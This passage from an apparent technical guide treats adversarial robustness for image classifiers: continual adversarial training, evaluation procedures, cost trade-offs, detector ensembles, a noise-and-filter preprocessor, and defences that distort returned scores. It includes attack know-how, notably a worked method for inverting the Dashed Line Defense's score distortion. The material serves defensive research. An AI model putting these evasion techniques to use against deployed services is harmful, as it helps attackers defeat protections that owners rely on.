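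New attacks often appear after a network is in use. Continual robust training fine-tunes the existing network on each new attack instead of retraining from scratch. Dai and colleagues began with L2 attacks, then added StAdv, L∞ attacks and a recolouring attack in turn, with ten epochs of fine-tuning for each.

Fine-tuning the network only on the newest attack reduced its protection against earlier ones. Training on StAdv raised accuracy against it from 2.1% to 54.5% but lowered accuracy against L2 attacks from 69.7% to 45.5%. Training next on L∞ attacks cut accuracy against StAdv to 11.2%, and training on recolouring attacks then cut it to 3.9%.

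The obvious remedy is to keep training on the old attacks as well. One method, from Croce and Hein, picks one attack for each batch and chooses the attacks that cause the most errors more often. Dai and colleagues add a penalty to the loss:

λ · max ‖z(x′) − z(x)‖₂

Here z(x) and z(x′) are the class scores for the clean and attacked images, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. They prove that the gap between the network's losses under two attacks can't be much larger than a constant times the sum of the average distances the attacks can move the scores. Keeping the scores steady under both attacks therefore limits the gap.

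The table compares the networks after all four attacks. An image counts in the second column only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack. The hours for initial training and for training from scratch include only the time up to the best epoch.

| Method | Correct under all four attacks | Average over the four | Hours for the last update | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune on the newest attack | 2.5% | 42.3% | 3.1 | 16.1 |
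| Fine-tune with attacks chosen by error | 29.4% | 54.4% | 2.3 | 15.7 |
| The same, with the penalty throughout | 34.9% | 58.9% | 3.4 | 26.9 |
| Fine-tune with MAX | 36.0% | 57.7% | 8.5 | 26.8 |
| Train from scratch with MAX | 37.4% | 54.2% | – | 61.1 |

Fine-tuning with MAX did slightly better than the penalty against all four attacks together and took about the same time in total. But the penalty allows a faster response to each new attack and protects the network better before the attack arrives. After the initial L2 training, the network had 48.2% accuracy against StAdv with the penalty, compared with 2.1% without it. In a separate experiment with half the penalty weight, accuracy was 17.4%.

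Training from scratch did better than continual training on CIFAR-100 and a small subset of ImageNet, so an owner who has time for a full retraining run should try both.

### Weak classes

Adversarial training can leave one class much weaker than the rest. The remedy is to give that class's loss more weight in training. With ten equally common classes, doubling the loss for cats raises their share of the total loss weight from 10% to 18%. The survey *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025) describes a method called CFA that goes further, adjusting the attack settings for each class during training and changing the averaging of model weights to protect the least robust class.

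The defender should choose the class to strengthen on one set of images and measure the improvement on another. Suppose all ten classes have a true robust accuracy of 50% and the tester has 100 images of each. The lowest-scoring class will typically score about 42% by chance. Its expected score on new images is 50%, so giving it more weight in training would seem to gain 8 points even if it had no effect. The tester should also check the other classes, since they now have less influence on training.

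### Why results on the training attack don't carry over

Adversarial training lowers the loss on the images that one attack finds. It can do this by moving class boundaries away from each training image in every direction, by moving them only where the attack searches, or by making the gradient misleading. Accuracy against the training attack rises in all three cases, so it doesn't distinguish between them.

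In their last round of fine-tuning, Dai and colleagues trained only on the newest attack, recolouring. Accuracy against recolouring rose from 63.5% to 69.0%, but accuracy against L∞ attacks fell from 41.6% to 29.6%. A defender who tested only against recolouring would have missed this drop.

Protection against one attack sometimes extends to another, as it did from PGD to AutoAttack for Mądry's network, but only a separate test can show this. The defender needs attacks that are not used in training or in deciding how to revise it. These should search differently from the training attack, as Square Attack does, or change the image differently, as warping does; running PGD for more steps doesn't count as a new kind of attack.

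### A procedure for repeated rounds

Dai and colleagues define success by two limits on the loss and a grace period. The network's loss must stay within a strict limit for known attacks. When a new attack appears, a looser limit applies until the grace period ends. The procedure below turns these limits into minimum accuracies.

1. List the attacks and budgets that the network must withstand. Set a minimum clean accuracy, a minimum share of images that must survive all the known attacks, and a lower minimum for attacks that the network has never trained on. Set a deadline.
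2. Divide the images into training, validation and test sets. Reserve at least one attack for the final test.
3. Train the network. After each epoch, run at least ten steps of PGD on the validation images, and keep the best weights.
4. Build new attacks against those weights and run them on the validation images. Include larger budgets, a count of errors by class and the checks for gradient masking.
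5. If the network misses a minimum, identify the fault, make one change to the training and return to step 3. Repeat all the earlier attacks each time, because the change may have undone earlier protection.
6. Once the network exceeds every minimum by more than the margin of error, run the known and reserved attacks on the test images. If it passes, stop.
7. If it fails a reserved attack, add that attack to the known ones, reserve a different attack and set aside new test images.
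8. Stop without success at the deadline, or if two rounds in a row gain less than the margin of error. The defender should then consider another defence.

Some of the change in accuracy between rounds can come from randomness in training. In Pan's table, AutoAttack accuracy for random-start FGSM training had a standard deviation of 5.3 points between runs, compared with 0.08 for PGD training. With a fast method such as FGSM training, the defender should train several networks before crediting a gain to the revision.

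The figures in this table are illustrative. The tester uses 2,000 validation images, which gives a margin of error of about 2 points, and holds back the recolouring attack.

| Measurement | Minimum | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 80% | 85% | 83% |
| L∞ PGD, last epoch | – | 44% | 45% |
| L∞ PGD, best epoch | – | 51% | 47% |
| Warping | – | 6% | 50% |
| L∞ PGD and warping together | 35% | 5% | 38% |
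| The same on test images | 35% | not run | 37% |
| Recolouring on test images | 25% | not run | 57% |

In round 1, the network trains only on L∞ PGD examples. Robust accuracy falls by 7 points between the best epoch and the last, a sign of robust overfitting, so the tester keeps the weights from the best epoch. With these weights, the network still fails against warping, and it classifies only 5% of images correctly under both attacks. Early stopping can't fix that, because the network has never trained on warped images.

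For round 2, the defender fine-tunes the network on both attacks. L∞ accuracy drops by 4 points, but the share of images classified correctly under both attacks rises to 38%, 3 points above the minimum. The tester then runs the final test, and the network passes. If accuracy under recolouring had been only 20%, recolouring would have become the third known attack, and the defender would have needed another round.

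## Choosing and combining defences

Which defence to choose depends mainly on what the attacker can find out and what the owner can change. Tests of the undefended network help most with the details, such as the norm and budget to train for. They help less in choosing the kind of defence, because an attacker can switch to a weakness that the tests did not exploit.

### A decision procedure

1. Establish what the attacker can see. If the weights are public, or the network runs on devices that customers own, assume full access. If the network sits behind a service, find out whether it returns class scores or only labels, and how many queries one person can make.
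2. Ask whether the attacker could learn the defence. The safe answer is yes. If only a few trusted people can reach the system, cheap preprocessing may be enough for as long as the secret holds.
3. Ask whether the owner can retrain the network. If so, start with adversarial training. If not, look for a published robust network for the same task. Failing that, try a diffusion purifier, which leaves the classifier as it is.
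4. Ask whether the application needs a guarantee. Randomised smoothing can give one, but only for small L2 distances.
5. Ask whether the system may reject inputs. A detector makes sense only if someone can deal with the false alarms, so estimate their number from the daily traffic.
6. Set the longest acceptable delay. A tight limit rules out most purifiers and certification by smoothing, and may also rule out the largest robust networks.
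7. Use the diagnosis to settle the details. If a few large pixel changes fool the network, train against L0 attacks as well. If one class is weak, give it more weight.
8. Attack the result adaptively, and compare it with the simplest alternative under the same attack.

Suppose a website uses a network to block indecent photographs. Users learn only whether the site accepted a picture, the owner can retrain the network, and each decision must take less than a fifth of a second. The site receives 50,000 photographs a day, but its reviewers can check only 100. A detector with a 5% false-positive rate would send them about 2,500 harmless pictures a day, so step 5 rules it out. The time limit rules out the diffusion purifiers described earlier. That leaves adversarial training, with a cap on how many pictures one account can upload.

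The table compares the main options, including two recent ones. *A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial robustness in CNNs* (Stalder, Grewe and colleagues, 2026) puts random noise and a filter in front of an adversarially trained network. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) alters the scores that a service returns. The accuracies come from different datasets and budgets, so readers can't use them to rank the defences. They are more useful for seeing how much of each defence's protection survives a better attack.

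| Defence | Static or weaker attack | Strongest adaptive attack reported | Cost in clean accuracy | Training cost | Cost per image in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compression, smoothing or quilting (ImageNet, L2) | over 60% | 0% | about 6 points for quilting | None, or one retraining | Negligible for JPEG, high for total variation |
| Diffusion purifier, DiffPure (CIFAR-10, L∞) | 70.6% | 46.8% | 3 to 5 points for a similar purifier on web pages | None for the classifier, but needs a diffusion model | Many runs of a second network |
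| Feature squeezing (CIFAR-10) | 84.5% detected | 0% for an early version, with no limit on the change | Rejects about 5% of clean images | None | Four runs of the network |
| Adversarial training, a top network (CIFAR-10, L∞) | 75.28% | 73.10% | about 2 points, or 7.6 for the average robust network | At least 8 times as much per batch with 7-step PGD | None extra, but the best networks are large |
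| Randomised smoothing (ImageNet, L2 radius 0.5) | 71% certified | 71% certified | Grows with the noise | Training on noisy images, or a ready-made denoiser | Up to 100,000 runs for a certificate |
| Noise and filter with adversarial training (CIFAR-10, L∞) | 73.08% | 70.9% | None beyond adversarial training for this network | As for adversarial training | Under 1% extra |
| Altered scores (ImageNet, attacker with queries only) | 72.3% | 60.9% | Labels unchanged, scores distorted | None | Negligible |

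### How common attacks must be

The share of attacks at which adversarial training pays off depends on which two networks the owner compares. On CIFAR-10, RobustBench lists a standard WideResNet-28-10 with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. The most robust network in VanillaBench has 93.6% and 75.28%. Replacing the first with the second loses 1.18 points on ordinary images and gains 75.28 points on attacked ones. If a share a of all inputs are attacks, the two networks make equally many errors when

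(1 − a) × 1.18 = a × 75.28

which gives a = 1.18/76.46, or about 1.5%. Among 10,000 images, about 154 would then be attacks. The robust network would correctly classify about 116 of those, and would misclassify about 116 more of the ordinary images than the standard network does.

A standard accuracy of 94.78% is a low baseline, since Bunzel gives 96.0% for the same design and 99.5% for the best standard model of any design. A new network need not keep the old architecture, so the 99.5% model is a fair comparison. Against it, the robust network loses 5.9 points on ordinary images and, assuming the 99.5% model's robust accuracy is also zero, breaks even at about 7.3%.

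The robust accuracy in this calculation is slightly too high. The network uses MeanSparse, and RobustBench now reports that APGD with BPDA lowers its accuracy to 73.10%. The same network without MeanSparse has a robust accuracy of 73.71%, so the apparent gain from MeanSparse came from a weaker attack. Using 73.10% instead raises the break-even points to about 1.6% and 7.5%.

Both calculations weight all errors equally. If an error caused by an attacker is k times as harmful as an ordinary one, the break-even share is d/(d + k × r), where d is the loss in clean accuracy and r is the gain in robust accuracy. The table uses r = 73.10.

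| Clean accuracy of the standard model | Equal costs | Attack errors cost 10 times as much | Attack errors cost 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94.78% | 1.6% | 0.16% | 0.016% |
| 96.0% | 3.2% | 0.33% | 0.033% |
| 99.5% | 7.5% | 0.80% | 0.081% |

An owner who can estimate how often attacks occur can use the formula to work out how harmful they must be to justify adversarial training. If one input in 10,000 is an attack, adversarial training is better than the 99.5% model only when an error caused by an attacker does more than about 800 times as much harm as an ordinary one. That could be true of a malware scanner but is unlikely for an app that sorts holiday photographs.

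The calculation also assumes that every attack is strong enough to fool the standard model. Weaker attacks raise the break-even point. If real attacks left the standard model with 50% accuracy and the robust one with 85%, the gain would be only 35 points, and the robust model would match the 99.5% model only if about 14% of inputs were attacks. But limited access doesn't necessarily make attacks weak. In tests by Fu and colleagues, an attacker who saw only the class scores and could make 2,500 queries per image reduced an undefended ImageNet network's accuracy to 1.6%, with a perturbation budget of about 13/255.

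Robust accuracy counts each image once, but an attacker who can try five pictures needs to get only one past the filter. If the network withstands the attack on each picture with probability 0.731, independently of the others, it withstands all five with probability 0.731⁵, or 21%. Limiting the number of attempts can therefore add a lot to the protection that adversarial training provides.

### Combining weak defences

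If three detectors each miss 30% of attacks and their misses are independent, only 2.7% of attacks get past all three. This is the usual argument for combining weak defences, but an attacker who knows about all three can look for images that they all miss.

He et al., who broke feature squeezing, also tested this idea with three detectors that were not designed to work together. The first was a network trained to separate clean images from adversarial ones. The second did the same using values from the classifier's inner layers. The third estimated how typical an image's values were at the final hidden layer. The combined system rejected an image if any detector flagged it.

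To attack the classifier and all three detectors at once, they added an extra class meaning "rejected". Its score was the classifier's highest score multiplied by 1 + D, where D was the highest output of the three detectors and was positive when any of them flagged the input. If the classifier's highest score was 5, the extra class scored 6 and won when D was 0.2, but scored 4 and lost when D was −0.2. An ordinary Carlini–Wagner attack could then search for an input that received a wrong label other than "rejected".

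On CIFAR-10, the average L2 length of a successful perturbation rose 60%, from 0.11 without detectors to 0.18 with all three. A length of 0.18 is still equivalent to changing every pixel value by less than one 8-bit step.

Much of the weakness came from overlap between the detectors. Adversarial examples built only to evade the inner-layer detector also evaded the image-based one 51% of the time and the density estimate 92% of the time, so at least 43% must have evaded all three. By contrast, examples built to evade the density estimate evaded the other two only about a fifth of the time.

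A combination designed for diversity did somewhat better. It had one classifier for all ten handwritten digits and 20 specialists, each trained on a subset of the digits. Disagreement between them was treated as a sign of attack. He et al. added up the losses of the general classifier and every relevant specialist, and found images that all of them classified as the same wrong digit. The attack succeeded on every image tested, but the changes to the images had an average L2 length of 2.50, compared with 1.38 for a single classifier.

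In reply, the 2020 paper on the Athena framework argued that many weak defences could make a strong ensemble if they differed enough. Each member of the ensemble was a network that classified a transformed copy of the image, such as a rotated, shifted, noisy or denoised one, and a voting rule combined the answers. The paper compared five voting rules against nine attacks on handwritten digits, with attackers who ranged from knowing nothing about the defence to having full access to it.

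Diversity should help against static attacks, because an image built to fool one member is less likely to fool others that see different versions of it. It helps less against an attacker who optimises against all the members together. Pintor and colleagues attacked an ensemble trained for diversity and reduced its accuracy to zero. Handwritten digits are also the easiest case for image transformations, as the feature squeezing results showed. An owner planning to use such an ensemble on photographs should attack the combined vote with EOT or a summed loss, and compare the result with that of a single adversarially trained network that takes as long to run.

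### Gaussian noise with a bilateral filter

Stalder and colleagues (June 2026) make a more specific case for combining defences. During both training and use, their preprocessor adds Gaussian noise to every pixel value and then applies a bilateral filter many times. The noise has a variance of 0.032 on pixels scaled from 0 to 1, or a standard deviation of about 46/255.

A bilateral filter replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood. The weight of a neighbour falls with its distance and also with the difference in value:

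weight = exp(−distance²/2σₛ²) × exp(−difference²/2σᵣ²)

With σᵣ = 0.1 and a central pixel of 0.50, the second factor is 0.96 for a neighbour of 0.53 but only 0.0003 for one of 0.90. The filter therefore smooths small variations and preserves sharp edges.

Stalder's team gives a geometric reason for combining a filter with random noise. The misclassified images around a clean picture may form a thin thread that reaches close to the picture, or a thick region near the limit on how much an attacker may change it. A filter pulls an altered image back towards the clean one, which can take it out of the thick region but not off the thread. Random noise easily moves an image off the thread but may leave it inside the thick region. The proof assumes an ideal filter that never changes a clean image, and the researchers concede that no real filter meets this assumption.

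They tested the parts separately on CIFAR-10 with EfficientNet-B0, a small convolutional network. The L∞ budget was 0.03 and the L2 budget 0.51. Filters ran ten times unless the table gives another number.

| Defence | Clean | APGD, L∞ | PGD with EOT, L∞ | APGD, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.5% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 1.3% |
| Filter | 69.0% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 11.9% |
| Noise | 68.5% | 25.5% | 12.0% | 49.6% |
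| Noise, then filter | 67.9% | 36.5% | 18.9% | 58.5% |
| Filter, then noise | 67.5% | 28.1% | 15.1% | 54.1% |
| Noise, then 50 filters in use | 67.4% | 47.3% | 30.8% | 65.1% |
| Adversarial training with FGSM | 71.0% | 48.1% | 40.3% | 58.6% |

Under the L∞ attack, the filter alone added 0.8 points, the noise alone added 25.3, and the two together added 36.3. The combined gain exceeded the sum of the separate gains for four of the study's five attacks, all except L2. Stalder and colleagues call this effect supralinear.

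The attacks were too weak to establish how large the effect is. The L∞ version of APGD ran for ten steps and used one random draw of the noise at a time. The EOT attack ran for 50 steps and averaged only two draws per step, but it still cut the combined defence's accuracy from 36.5% to 18.9%. Under that attack, the form of adversarial training that needs the least compute kept 40.3% accuracy, well ahead of the best preprocessor.

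The Carlini–Wagner results are a clearer warning. The attack has no limit on perturbation size, so it should eventually fool the network on almost every image, yet the network with noise and filter kept 47.2% accuracy. The attack used κ = 0, which leaves an image only just across the class boundary, where fresh noise can push it back.

The effect did not appear on a second dataset, Imagenet10, which contains photographs in ten classes. Accuracy under the L∞ attack at 4/255 was 38.2% with noise alone and 37.9% with noise and the filter. The noise was stronger in this test, and the researchers suggest that each part may already have achieved most of the possible gain. An owner therefore can't assume that adding the filter will improve accuracy on other images.

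### The preprocessor with adversarial training

An owner who has already chosen adversarial training needs to know how much the preprocessor adds to it. Stalder's team trained WideResNets on CIFAR-10 using generated images and the TRADES loss, with and without the preprocessor, and attacked them at 8/255. EOT AutoAttack is a version of AutoAttack that averages gradients over random draws. In the last row, the figures without the preprocessor come from earlier work by Bartoldson and colleagues.

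| Network | Generated images | Clean, without and with | AutoAttack, without and with | EOT AutoAttack, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-4 | 1 million | 87.44%, 86.32% | 58.28%, 67.24% | 62.36% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 1 million | 88.96%, 88.24% | 61.60%, 69.60% | 67.2% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million | 90.12%, 90.52% | 64.40%, 73.08% | 70.9% |
| WideResNet-82-12 | 150 million without, 50 million with | 93.04%, 90.12% | 71.41%, 74.32% | 73.00% |

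The networks without the preprocessor involve no random choices, so plain AutoAttack is the right comparison for them, while the networks with it need EOT. Measured this way, the preprocessor's gain is 6.5 points instead of 8.7 for WideResNet-28-10 with 20 million images, and 1.6 instead of 2.9 for the largest network. The largest network also lost 2.9 points of clean accuracy, which the team attributes mostly to slight differences in training and to using a third of the generated images.

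Stalder and colleagues claim a lead of 0.6 points over the best earlier network, which had 73.71% robust accuracy. That lead depends on plain AutoAttack, because with EOT their network's robust accuracy is 73.00%, slightly below the earlier network's. The result is still notable because their network is about half the size and was trained for about a third as many epochs.

They also wrote an attack against this defence, called TABPDA. It leaves out the noise, which they reasoned averages to zero, and computes gradients for an image that has passed only through the filters. The preprocessor still raised robust accuracy by at least 5.5 points at the standard budget under every attack they tried on the two smaller designs, including TABPDA.

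TABPDA is weaker than the reasoning behind it suggests, because filtering a noiseless image doesn't give the average of many filtered noisy ones. If two neighbouring pixels have the same value in the clean image, the second factor in the filter's weight is 1 without noise. Noise typically makes the pixels differ by about 0.25, which reduces the factor to about 0.04 when σᵣ = 0.1. The filter therefore treats noisy images quite differently from the noiseless image that TABPDA uses, so the attack's gradient may point in a poor direction.

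Under ordinary attacks, the preprocessor's advantage was especially large at budgets above 8/255 and against L2 attacks, neither of which the networks had trained on. Under TABPDA, the large advantage at higher budgets disappeared. The researchers suspect that part of the gain came from gradient masking by the filter, and they attribute the rest to real robustness.

A stronger test would use EOT with at least 20 noisy copies at each step, doubling that number until accuracy stopped falling. If the gradient through 80 successive filters proved unreliable, BPDA could replace it. No one outside the team appears to have published a re-test, and RobustBench's rules exclude randomised defences.

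The preprocessor requires little enough computation to be worth trying despite these doubts. Eighty filters add about 0.3% to the computation of a WideResNet-28-10, and the team trained that network in about a week on four consumer graphics cards. They estimate that the preprocessor matches the accuracy of earlier networks with 15% to 50% of the training computation. This estimate also uses plain AutoAttack, so the true saving is probably smaller.

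### Attackers who can only query the network

An attacker without the weights can still use the class scores to search for adversarial examples, as Square Attack does. A service can disrupt this by altering the scores it returns while keeping the top label the same. This defence needs no retraining and doesn't affect clean accuracy, but it can't stop an attacker who builds adversarial examples on a substitute network or uses only the labels.

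The best-known version is Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA), from 2022. Its linear form divides the range of margins between the top two scores into intervals and reverses the order within each, so that an image closer to being misclassified appears further from it. An attacker can respond by searching for larger margins instead of smaller ones. A later form uses a sine curve, which alternately rises and falls, to prevent this.

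Fu and colleagues showed that a simple change defeats both forms. Their "reverse" attack minimises the reported margin until it stops making progress, then switches to maximising it, and keeps alternating. They also tried accepting some apparently worse changes, either at a fixed rate ("explore") or at a rate that falls over time ("annealing"). The table gives accuracy for WideResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet photographs that it had classified correctly, with L∞ changes of up to 0.05 and 2,500 queries per image. RND, another defence, adds random noise to the input.

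| Version of Square Attack | No defence | RND | AAA, sine | AAA, linear | Dashed Line Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.6% | 53.3% | 52.4% | 73.4% | 72.3% |
| Explore | 36.4% | 53.1% | 55.8% | 70.8% | 64.8% |
| Annealing | 58.1% | 56.2% | 55.9% | 61.9% | 60.9% |
| Reverse | 5.9% | 55.7% | 36.8% | 22.2% | 71.9% |

Dashed Line Defense (DLD), which Fu's team proposes, also divides the margins into intervals. Within an interval that starts at b and has width τ, it reports a true margin L as one of two values:

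high = b + hτ + (1 − h)(L − b)

low = b + hτ − h(L − b)

The choice between them switches many times within each interval. With τ = 6 and h = 0.3, a true margin of 9.0 appears as 9.9 and one of 9.3 appears as 6.81. The attacker would therefore prefer the second image, although the first is closer to an error.

DLD's lowest accuracy in these tests was 60.9%, under annealing, and Fu and colleagues treat this as its worst case. But annealing is a weak attack, since it left the undefended network with 58.1% accuracy, while the standard attack reduced it to 1.6%. The 60.9% result is therefore little evidence of how much DLD helps against a capable attacker.

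The formula also suggests a much better attack. High values lie above b + hτ and low values below it, so anyone who knows τ and h can tell which rule the defence used and reverse it. In the example, the dividing line is 6 + 1.8 = 7.8. A reported 9.9 is above the line, so the true margin is 6 + (9.9 − 7.8)/0.7 = 9.0, while a reported 6.81 is below it and gives a true margin of 6 + (7.8 − 6.81)/0.3 = 9.3.

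An attacker who makes this correction after every query is in effect attacking the undefended network, which kept 1.6%. None of the four attacks in the table does this. The random version of DLD has the same weakness, because its two possible values also lie on opposite sides of the line. DLD's protection therefore depends on keeping two numbers secret, and an attacker might be able to estimate them from jumps in the reported scores.

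*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) describes Gradient Confusion Defense (GCD), which changes the scores in a less predictable way. GCD computes how the true margin responds to each pixel, then chooses new class probabilities that keep the top label the same but should make the reported margin point in a misleading direction. Within 1,000 queries, the defence reduced the success rate of the L∞ Square Attack from 97.90% to 33.83% on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, and from 99.38% to 30.71% on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18.

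Javeri and colleagues ran their adaptive tests on ViT-B/16 with two existing methods. EOT, averaging ten answers at a time, succeeded on 24.04% of images. An attack that alternates between minimising and maximising, like the reverse attack above, succeeded on 30.12%. Both rates are below the 33.83% for the plain L∞ attack, although they don't state which norm the adaptive attacks used. EOT is an especially poor choice because GCD always returns the same answer for the same image, so averaging ten answers uses ten queries and gains nothing. Neither method exploits how GCD works, so the defence still needs a proper adaptive test.

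GCD also has practical drawbacks. It computes gradients for every query, which adds about 15% to the running time. The returned probabilities differed from the true ones by an average L1 distance of 0.58, out of a maximum of 2. That is a large distortion for a customer who relies on the scores, for example to decide which cases to send to a person.

If customers don't need scores, returning only the label is simpler than altering the scores and gives the attacker less information. Attacks that use only labels usually need more queries, so this works best with a limit on queries. An owner who has to return scores can add one of these defences to an adversarially trained network, but should count only on the robust accuracy the network has without it.

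### NIST's advice

NIST's 2025 taxonomy gives a similar order of preference. Of the many proposed defences against adversarial examples, it singles out three kinds that have held up: adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification, which proves mathematically that no permitted change can alter a network's answer. The list does not include input filters or detectors.

The taxonomy notes that all three have drawbacks. Formal verification, for example, scales poorly to large networks and supports only some of the operations they use. NIST advises testing any new defence against strong adaptive attacks. It also warns that an organisation may be unable to maximise both accuracy and robustness, and has to decide which matters more for the system. Because the available defences are limited, it suggests that organisations consider measures beyond adversarial testing and decide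 how much risk they will accept.
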